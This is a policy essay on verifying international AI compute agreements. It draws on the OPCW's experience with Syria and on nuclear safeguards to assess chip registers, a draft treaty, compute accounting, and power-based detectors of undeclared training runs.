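In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote. According to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), this was the first time they had punished a member in this way. They could do this because no country has a veto in the OPCW. In the Security Council, Russia had used its veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks.

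### After the Assad government fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. OPCW teams have been visiting sites since March 2025 and have found a programme much larger than the declared one. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, reports 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. By then the teams had visited more than 20 locations in about 14 months. At that pace, visiting the remaining 80 or so would take over four more years.

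In early May 2026 inspectors went to several undeclared sites in the centre and north of the country and found dozens of undeclared munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). By September the new government had found or declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. By October the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency.

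In November, Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, told the annual conference that a team of inspectors had just identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work.

Cooperation has not kept the evidence safe. In August 2025 experts from the former programme told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, which might have counted as chemical weapons. The Secretariat and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit because nobody could guarantee the team's security, and the Secretariat advised Syria to leave the cylinders where they were. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where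 the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

Soldiers in a poor country after a civil war have reasons to sell scrap metal, so this may be innocent. But five months passed between the tip and the visit, and the OPCW will probably never be able to say for certain what the cylinders contained, much as if someone had hidden them on purpose.

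In May 2026, nearly a year and a half after the change of government, the count was still 7 issues resolved and 19 outstanding. The files are large and the analysis is slow, and fighting in the region forced the staff to leave Syria in March and suspend their work there. Some evidence no longer exists. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, and Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said the air strikes were one reason it is difficult to trace what remains. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes him as doubting that Syria will ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

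The member states seem to have accepted this. In 2021 they had required Syria to meet all three of the 2020 demands before regaining its rights. In November 2025 they changed the rule to let the Executive Council restore those rights in light of "any progress made". Syria had still met none of the demands in full by late May, and on 9 July the Council restored its vote. Naharnet reports that the Council was rewarding "constructive engagement" and Syria's willingness to destroy the hidden stocks. Continuing to punish a government that was opening its predecessor's stores would have been perverse. Still, the standard shifted from a complete declaration to honest effort, because even a willing government could not declare everything.

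A body that adds up compute would have more trouble making that shift. The OPCW can accept a nearly complete declaration and destroy whatever turns up later. But when a training run's total is close to the limit, even a small omission may determine whether the developer has broken the agreement.

### What a refusal is worth

On a more hopeful reading of both cases, an inspection right can be useful even if no inspection takes place, because other governments learn something from a refusal and gain grounds to act. North Korea's refusal turned an obscure argument about isotopes into a formal finding within two months. When Syria failed to respond for 90 days, the other members had a clear breach to vote on and did not need to prove what any particular warehouse contained. An honest state can usually clear its name by allowing an inspection, so refusing one invites suspicion.

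How much suspicion depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose that governments think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, that a cheat would refuse an inspection 80% of the time and that an honest state would refuse 10% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the state is cheating is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

If honest states refuse 40% of the time to protect military or commercial secrets, the same refusal raises the chance to only 18%. North Korea tried to look like such a state by claiming that the two sites were military. The attempt failed largely because the samples had already shown that the declaration was wrong.

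An agreement can therefore make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation by removing legitimate reasons to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with "managed access", under which the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers from view or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. AI developers would want similar protection for their models and training methods. Without it, honest companies and their governments would often refuse inspections, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a violation.

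The optimistic view is weaker on penalties. Both agencies reached a formal judgement, but both states carried on. Losing technical assistance mattered little to a North Korean government that wanted nuclear weapons, as did losing voting rights in The Hague to a Syrian government fighting a civil war. Syria's hidden munitions came to light after an armed rebellion had overthrown the government, more than five years after the sanction-backed deadline expired. Heavier penalties were available in principle, but they depended on the Security Council and on powerful states that had allies to protect or other deals to make. The problem could be worse in AI, because the states with the most advanced developers are among those best able to block a penalty.

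A refusal also leaves inspectors without a figure. The Board could find North Korea in breach without knowing how much plutonium was missing, but a training-run total needs a figure for every part. States could agree in advance to count a site at full capacity if its host refuses an inspection. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation in the European Commission's example, 20,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, most of a 10^26 FLOP limit. The host state would then have a strong reason to let inspectors in and show that the true figure was lower. This rule would work only if the agency already knew that the site existed and roughly how many chips it held.

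## Proposed international registers of AI chips

Several groups of researchers have proposed an international register of AI chips, so that an agency would know how many chips each site held before any dispute began. Unlike computation, AI chips are manufactured goods that can be listed on customs forms, and they have serial numbers that both the seller and the buyer have reasons to record.

### From nuclear accounts to chip accounts

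In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) adapted nuclear accountancy to AI chips in some detail and credited Yonadav Shavit's concurrent work with describing chip accounts. Baker wanted to show that inspectors could check such accounts mainly with methods states had already accepted in nuclear arms control, and did not propose the scheme as a policy.

In this scheme every state tells an international organisation the location, type and identifier of each of its advanced AI chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors then pick identifiers at random from a data centre's list and ask the operator to show them those chips. They also count the chips in the server rooms, in case the operator has left some off the list. An operator might claim that the requested chips had just been shipped out, so Baker suggests a minimum time that each site must keep a chip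 before sending it on.

Random checks work well against large diversions. Suppose that an operator has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask for 60 chips, the chance that at least one of them is missing is about

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

If the operator has moved only 50 chips, the same sample has a 26% chance of detecting this, and inspectors would have to sample nearly 600 chips to restore a 95% chance.

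These checks start from a list that the operator supplied. That is risky, because Baker's history of nuclear verification shows that safeguards focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. The scheme therefore adds satellites, monitoring of equipment purchases, challenge inspections and human sources. Baker tentatively judges the whole scheme to be highly reliable, but nobody has tried it.

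### The register in a draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement that puts the idea into treaty language. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires states to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get it approved. Because a state could choose not to report a run, the draft also controls the chips.

The proposed register measures computing speed in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one H100. States would have to register every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A cluster just under the registration limit could therefore complete a small reportable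 training run in about a week, but would need about two years to break the ban.

A reporting threshold for each site lets people avoid reporting by splitting their chips among many sites, as in the earlier example of 60 small data centres. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, have fast connections between them or work together on a task, and it forbids states to break up clusters to avoid registration. These rules cover scattered chips, but someone still has to discover that the chips are working together. The drafters expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

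Each state declares the clusters within its jurisdiction, so in practice the duty falls on the host state. The host state has 120 days to submit the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and must update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips must give the treaty's technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval. If the chips are going abroad, the sending and receiving states must coordinate with that body on the route, custody and receipt. A broken chip remains on the register as a working chip until the body has certified its destruction.

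The technical body coordinates verification under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Both countries also conduct their own verification and receive all the technical body's information.

If the evidence contradicts the register, any state can question the state concerned, which must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that is not satisfied with the answer can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's call. The Council can also act on the technical body's own analysis, so that body, unlike the OPCW's Secretariat, would not have to wait for a government to complain. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

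The proposal is weak on challenge inspections, which need the consensus of the Council. The United States and China, where inspections would matter most, could each block an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto. The two powers may be unwilling to sign anything stricter, but under this rule the register's most important entries depend on the signatories' routine cooperation and on each power's intelligence about the other.

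### Comparing lists one chip at a time

For accounting purposes, AI chips resemble nuclear fuel assemblies, which inspectors count rather than weigh. The exporter's and importer's lists should therefore match exactly, with no allowance for measurement error. If an exporter lists 1,000 chips and the importer lists 998, the agency can identify the other two by serial number and ask where they are.

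Comparing serial numbers can also uncover discrepancies when the totals match. Suppose the exporter and importer both list 1,000 chips, but five of the importer's serial numbers belong to chips the exporter never shipped. The lists would then show five missing chips and five unexplained ones. The OPCW cannot make a similar comparison for triethanolamine, because one tonne is hard to tell apart from another.

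A chip register partly solves the problem of omissions from a total. If a host state leaves a data centre out of the register, the serial numbers of its chips remain unmatched on the exporter's or manufacturer's list, even if nobody reports the computation.

The second report has to come from outside the state that files the first. For most chips it could, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, including those for American data centres. Taiwan's disputed status would prevent it from joining a treaty in the usual way, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections. A country that makes chips for its own use would file both reports itself. The main example is China, where Huawei makes AI chips mostly for the domestic market. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research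 group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The exception is small for now, but a treaty that restricted chip exports would give China more reason to make its own chips.

The agency may often find a difference even though the expected difference is zero. Chip makers frequently deliver to companies that assemble servers, and the chips may not be in use in a data centre until weeks or months later. Clerks mistype serial numbers, and technicians swap failed chips for spares. Similar problems have left IAEA staff to match most foreign nuclear transfers by hand. With serial numbers, somebody can investigate a mismatch because it concerns one chip with a known history.

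### What the proposals have in common

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven include a register of chip locations. Six would track chip production, and five would require reports on how owners use their computing capacity. Only four include all three measures.

The eight proposals are not independent, so the count somewhat overstates their agreement. Aaron Scher, for example, is the lead author of two. Still, the proposals agree far more on registers than on limits. Four of them name a limit on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Negotiators could start a register before agreeing on a limit.

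Tracking production would keep new chips on the register, and it looks feasible because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding chips already in use is harder. Satellites can identify a data centre by its cooling equipment if it draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. In the one test Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

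### How many chips researchers can trace

Outsiders can already trace the owners of most AI chips without a treaty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Citing it, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, have a known corporate owner. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI elsewhere equates one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of its total. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

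It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of only 15% for chips at identified sites. By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity at 86 sites. Much of that progress must come from more research effort. This is encouraging for a register, because an agency would have more staff than a research group and a legal right to ask for information.

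The data do not assign the remaining 4.5 million to individual companies, but that does not mean they are hidden. About 1.1 million belong to buyers in China. The other 3.4 million fall under "Other", which Epoch AI describes as including smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories. CoreWeave, one of the cloud companies, had 850 megawatts of data centres in operation and probably owned more computing capacity at the end of 2025 than Elon Musk's xAI. It is in "Other" because nobody had made a separate estimate for it, not because it is secret.

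Chips can also appear untraced because of an accounting error, so an agency that treated every untraced chip as a suspected violation could end up searching for chips that do not exist. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents.

Some chips, however, are hidden. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls, and in September 2026 Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia alone. Buyers of smuggled chips would be unlikely to register them. As with chemical discrepancies, the useful figure would be the number of chips still missing after the agency had asked the obvious owners.

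### The most that registered chips could compute

A register does not record computation, but it does limit how much there can have been:

maximum computation = chips × peak rate × time × utilisation

This is the European Commission's hardware formula with registered chips in place of the chips a developer says it used. Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s over 90 days, the longest interval between updates in the draft treaty. The result depends on how hard the chips work and on the number format, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones:

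| Number format | At 50% of peak | At 100% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

No training run keeps its chips at 100% utilization, so 50% gives a better estimate of what happened. For an upper bound, the agency should use the bottom right-hand figure, because a developer could exceed any of the lower ones by running its chips efficiently or choosing a different format.

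If the home state declares 2 × 10^26 FLOP for this site and period, either the figure is too high or some of the site's chips are missing from the register. The agency can also add the maximums for several countries, and no training run that used only registered chips can have exceeded the sum. The maximum alone may be enough to rule out a small site. Fewer than about 65 H100s could not perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days even at full speed, so under the draft's limit the agency could ignore a site of that size unless it was working with other sites or the run lasted longer.

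For large sites, the bound does little to verify a declaration. Suppose the host state declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training at the data centre in the table. The chips could have performed seven times as much, but they may have spent the rest of the period doing more of the same training run, training another company's model, answering chatbot users' questions or standing idle. The register entry would be the same in each case, so telling them apart requires measurements of what the chips did.

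The bound also holds only if the register is nearly complete. A register that omitted 1 per cent of chips would be impressive by the standards of chemical trade, but it could still miss a very large violation. One per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, which at half their peak 8-bit speed could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than 1,500 times the draft's limit.

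### Owner, location and user in three states

A sceptic could object that registering chips by country makes no sense when a company in state A may own chips in state B and rent them to a developer in state C. Such arrangements are common in AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use capacity rented from cloud companies, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

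A chip can have an owner in one country and a user in another, but it is in only one place at a time, so the state where it is located registers it. If another state also lists it, the same serial number appears twice and the agency deletes one entry. Declarations of FLOP have no equivalent identifier for finding duplicates. Baker adds that a violation found through chip accounts would be traceable to a particular facility, its owner and its host state, each of which could be questioned.

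The objection is much stronger when the agency wants to know whose model the chips trained. State B's register entry would not name the developer in state C, and a cloud company's customers can change many times between quarterly updates. In their rules on research, Scher and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They make each state responsible for the activities on its own territory, so no state may ignore its part, but state B still wouldn't know whose model its chips were training.

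The cloud company in state A is most likely to know who used its chips, because it bills its customers. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Even if the company answered honestly, the agency would learn only a customer's name and a number of chip-hours, and the customer may have used those hours on several models.

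## Checking how much computation a data centre has performed

A cloud company's bill shows how many chip-hours a customer bought, but not how much the chips computed in those hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI chip may run at less than 1% of its peak speed or at around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. To test a FLOP declaration, inspectors therefore need a way to estimate operations from things they can measure, such as hours and electricity.

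### How compute accounting works

Baker and colleagues call their method compute accounting. Inspectors estimate all the computation a data centre performed over some period, confirm that the workloads its operator declared really ran, and see how much remains:

unexplained computation = estimated total − computation the declared workloads account for

If few enough chip-hours are unaccounted for, nobody can have used the site for a large undeclared training run. In Scher and Thiergart's version of this argument, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

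An international agency could then compare the declarations with its own figure, as the IAEA does at bulk plants. This would help most when the home and host states have both simply passed on the developer's number.

Totalling a data centre's computation resembles drawing up a nuclear material balance, except that there is no physical stock to count, so inspectors have to measure the computation while it happens or check it later against stored records.

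When an agency adds up states' declarations, a cheat leaves work out, but in compute accounting a cheat may instead declare work that never ran, to cover for chip-hours that went to a secret project. Inspectors therefore have to test the declared work before crediting it. They can calculate how many operations the declared model, data and code require, and re-run portions of the work on a cluster that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart call such a cluster "a tall order". They must also check that the operator hasn't declared the same work twice. The operator has to keep training data and users' prompts for checking, some of them highly confidential. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it.

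An agreement could try to account for a resource other than compute. Baker and colleagues compare the candidates by how far each serves only large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Specialisation matters because it lets inspectors monitor the resource without also monitoring a great deal of unrelated business. High-end chips do well on both criteria. Algorithms are fairly specialised but take up almost no space, and datasets are just as easy to hide. Researchers can work on things other than large-scale AI. Water is less suitable because some data centres use hardly any. Electricity needs large, visible equipment but has many other uses, although it is still useful as evidence of what the chips did.

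### Three ways to do the sum

Model operations are the unique operations that a workload requires, while hardware operations are all the operations the chip executes, including repeats. The hardware count is usually higher because developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed.

Baker and colleagues set out three options:

| Option | How inspectors estimate the total | How they credit declared work | What they have to assume |
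|---|---|---|---|
| A | Count active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation) | The operator ran the declared work efficiently |
| B | Infer hardware operations from power draw and other readings | Declared model operations × an agreed ratio of hardware to model operations | Readings convert reliably into operations, and the operator keeps repetition within the agreed ratio |
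| C | Count active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose physical pattern matches a verified workload | The operator can't squeeze the work into fewer hours and keep the same pattern |

For option A, take a data centre with 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares a 16-bit training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At peak speed an H100 performs 3.56 × 10^18 such operations an hour, and the inspectors assume 50% utilisation:

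3 × 10^25 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 16.9 million chip-hours

That leaves 4.7 million chip-hours, or 22%, unexplained. The operator may be hiding something, or its software may have reached only 39% utilisation, in which case the declared run took all 21.6 million hours. A more skilled operator that reached 60% would have finished the run in 14 million hours. Inspectors would still attribute 16.9 million hours to it, and the operator could use the remaining 2.9 million to secretly perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

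Baker and colleagues want inspectors to assume a high utilisation, so that a cheat gains nothing by exceeding the estimate. But honest operators with slower software then can't account for all their chip-hours. To limit this problem, inspectors could assume the best utilisation that engineers achieve in practice instead of a theoretical maximum, and could help slower operators reach it. Utilisation of around 50% is already common in training.

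Under option B, inspectors estimate the computation by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations per unit of energy. That number depends on the type of operation, the traffic between chip and memory, the clock speed, the temperature and the wear on the chip. The same energy reading may therefore fit several workloads, and the operator has to produce the results of one of them.

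This lets an operator declare less work than it did when its servers differ. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator that ran 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, hiding half the operations. Baker and colleagues would prevent this by requiring operators to give each server roughly the work it does best.

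Setting the agreed ratio in option B to 1 would also make training considerably less efficient, because that ratio allows no repetition. It would have little effect on answering chatbot users, because that work involves no such repetition by default.

Under Option C, inspectors learn what a verified workload looks like in power draw or network traffic, then count the hours that match that pattern, so they don't need to convert anything into FLOP. Option C can be combined with either Option A or Option B. Options A and B conflict for training workloads, at least in their strictest forms, because the most efficient way to train usually repeats some operations, while a ratio of 1 assumes that the operator repeated none.

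Chip-hours look fairly easy to count. Electricity meters on the unit that powers each server could count them, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering.

### Why two honest totals can differ

The inspectors' remainder will not be zero even if nobody cheats, for much the same reasons that two honest governments may report different totals. Suppose that a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a run, and that someone else makes an honest estimate of the same work:

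| Reason for the difference | Developer's figure | Other party's figure |
|---|---|---|
| The other party includes recomputation | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| The other party assumes 40% utilisation instead of 50% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| The other party uses the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| The other party includes experiments that took a fifth as much compute again | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

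The first row follows from the formula 6 × P × D. For each parameter and token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes two operations, and the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the parameters, takes four. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the total from six to about eight. The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of their count, but power meter readings include the electricity it uses.

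The factor of two in the third row comes from the H100's extra speed on 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. This avoids the need for conversion factors between precisions, but a host state that knows only the number of chip-hours must find out which format the developer used.

Disagreements over what belongs in the total are harder to bound. For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. It uses the broader cumulative count only to decide whether a model belongs in the most powerful class. A developer does not have to include the compute for a separate model that scores answers during training, or for an older model whose outputs it uses to teach the new one. The list of exclusions does not include work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a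 saved copy. A host state that counts chip-hours would count all three.

Fine-tuning by the original developer before release counts towards the cumulative total. When another company fine-tunes the model, the Commission's indicative test for whether it has made a new model is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The training a host state sees may therefore count towards the first developer's total, a second developer's total, or no reported total.

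The Commission wrote these guidelines for companies that need to know whether the AI Act applies to them and what it requires. The guidelines concern only that Act and do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 30% margin allows for the difficulty of estimating precisely, for example before a run has finished. It is a tolerance for a company's best judgement and is not based on measured errors in real estimates. An international agency that used it as a discrepancy threshold would have no evidence that honest declarations stay within it.

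The guidelines also require developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty, which is more useful to an agency. With those records, two governments could work out which row of the table explains their difference. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests may not have been about compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written by outside experts for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, points to the need for standard methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs.

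### A declared 10^25 FLOP that was really 1.5 × 10^25

A developer might declare a training run as 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The unexplained 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be a third of the chips' total and five times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Recomputation could explain much of the discrepancy. If the declaration covers model operations and the developer recomputed every forward pass, the hardware total should be 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. That would reduce the unexplained part to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above the draft limit.

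If the inspectors had used option A, utilisation could explain the whole discrepancy. They would have no direct count of operations, only about 8.4 million H100-hours, which come to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 10^25 at 33%, a mediocre but believable rate. To tell slow software from a second training run, they would have to re-run part of the declared work on similar chips and time it.

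This declaration would fall outside the Commission's margin, since a report of 10^25 FLOP allows for true values only up to 1.3 × 10^25. But a developer that reported 1.16 × 10^25 for the same run would be just inside the margin while omitting 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### What a power meter can establish

Option B needs good measurements of electricity, which already exist. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, analysed data from the Caltech campus, where two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. This is 25 times better than the meters' rated accuracy, and better than most nuclear operators can achieve in any measurement.

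Energy use is hard to convert to FLOP because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assumed a perfect meter and asked how much undeclared computation an operator could still hide from it. In their measurements on Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, the energy for one operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Number format made by far the largest difference, but the values of the numbers also changed the energy used by a factor of nearly two.

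Inspectors who confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers narrow the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. They must still accept any energy reading that honest work could have produced. If the declared work actually cost less than the maximum, the operator can spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

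Overhead here means the power a chip draws for anything other than computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work can hide more undeclared work but leaves less time for it, so the worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The hidden work could then reach 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. This is possible because Kimpson and colleagues measure capacity in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work could use a faster 8-bit format.

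That figure is a ceiling that assumes everything favours the operator at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. The true worst case with a meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower value is far too large for an agreement with a tight limit.

Further knowledge lowers the ceiling, provided that the inspectors have everything in the rows above as well:

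| What the inspectors know or can assume | Most that could stay hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy as the real AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in working condition throughout, not cold and idle | 0.059 |

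The second row is the hardest to achieve. Inspectors would need to know the chip's clock speed, and no independent way to observe it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the ceiling at about 1. The row also assumes that the inspectors' chips and the operator's differ little in energy efficiency. Kimpson and colleagues measured that difference only across chips of the same model. They took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, whereas inspectors would use an external meter that also picks up other equipment.

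For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, even a 5.9% share would be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the draft treaty's limit. H100s would have their own percentage, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

### Recognising undeclared training

Option C checks whether the chips are doing the kind of work the operator declared, which is an easier question to answer. During a large training run, the chips compute hard, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle.

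Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In their simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best evasion strategy they tried hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the strategy also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a computer model, not a real data centre. Other workloads with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

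Kimpson (2026) ran a physical experiment on a much smaller scale for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamping a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre AI chip. The sensor took nearly 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of current. All the AI work used one model with 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's example.

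Kimpson trained the monitor only on recordings of the permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle, so it had no examples of AI training. The monitor compared the current with those recordings in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows did not resemble them. An inspector using such a monitor doesn't have to guess in advance how an operator might disguise a training run.

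On the test day, Kimpson mixed episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into the declared text generation. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Separate recordings tested five kinds of disguise, none of which adapted to the monitor. For each kind, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in which disguised training ran.

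The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 8.35 of those hours, and the false alarm came during the idle time. Declared text generation produced no false alarms, but it lasted only 28.5 minutes, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

False alarms would matter more at a real site. With one monitor per chip and one false alarm per monitor every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Since a large training run uses many chips at once, inspectors could respond only when many monitors raised an alarm at the same time, but Kimpson tested only one chip and one sensor.

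The method also depends on a reference recording that is complete and free of tampering. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly whenever that work runs, which at least alerts inspectors to the problem. A faulty recording can also make the monitor miss training without any warning, and an operator could try to cause this by tampering with the recording. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. A data centre that served many models would need a much larger reference, and nobody knows how well the method would work there.

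An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. Ordinary scientific computing set the monitor off almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation but does not establish a violation. An alarm also does not measure FLOP, so an agency could use it to decide which sites to examine but could not add it to a training-run total.

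### The remainder an inspector should expect

Computation therefore behaves like bulk nuclear material. Two honestly reported figures for the same work will usually differ, and some of the estimated total will remain unexplained. If inspectors use cautious assumptions, as Baker and colleagues recommend, sites that report honestly will tend to show a shortfall each time. Like the error from a badly calibrated scale, this shortfall would not average out over many sites.

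The IAEA can compare a plant's result with the uncertainty it expects for that type of plant, based on years of operation. No field-tested error figure yet exists for a whole data centre. The Caltech meters measured electricity, Kimpson's experiment covered one chip, and the site-wide detector has only simulated results. Kimpson and colleagues decline to extend their figure of 0.059 to a facility, because how much an operator can hide depends on how it spreads declared work over thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the methods. In a useful first trial, a cooperative company would run known workloads at a real site while outsiders tried to work out the total.

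Until then, agencies would have to deal with many ambiguous results. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a closer examination of the site. Inspectors could then ask for more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The IAEA often responds to an ambiguous finding by having a plant repeat its inventory. The nearest equivalent for a data centre is to re-run more of the declared work, which is possible only while the operator still has the code and data.

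## A worked example: merging three states' declarations into one training total

An ambiguous finding at one data centre affects only one of the figures in a training run's compute total. When several states host parts of a run, an agency has to add several uncertain figures, choose which discrepancies between reports to investigate, and decide what to do when the total is close to the compute limit.

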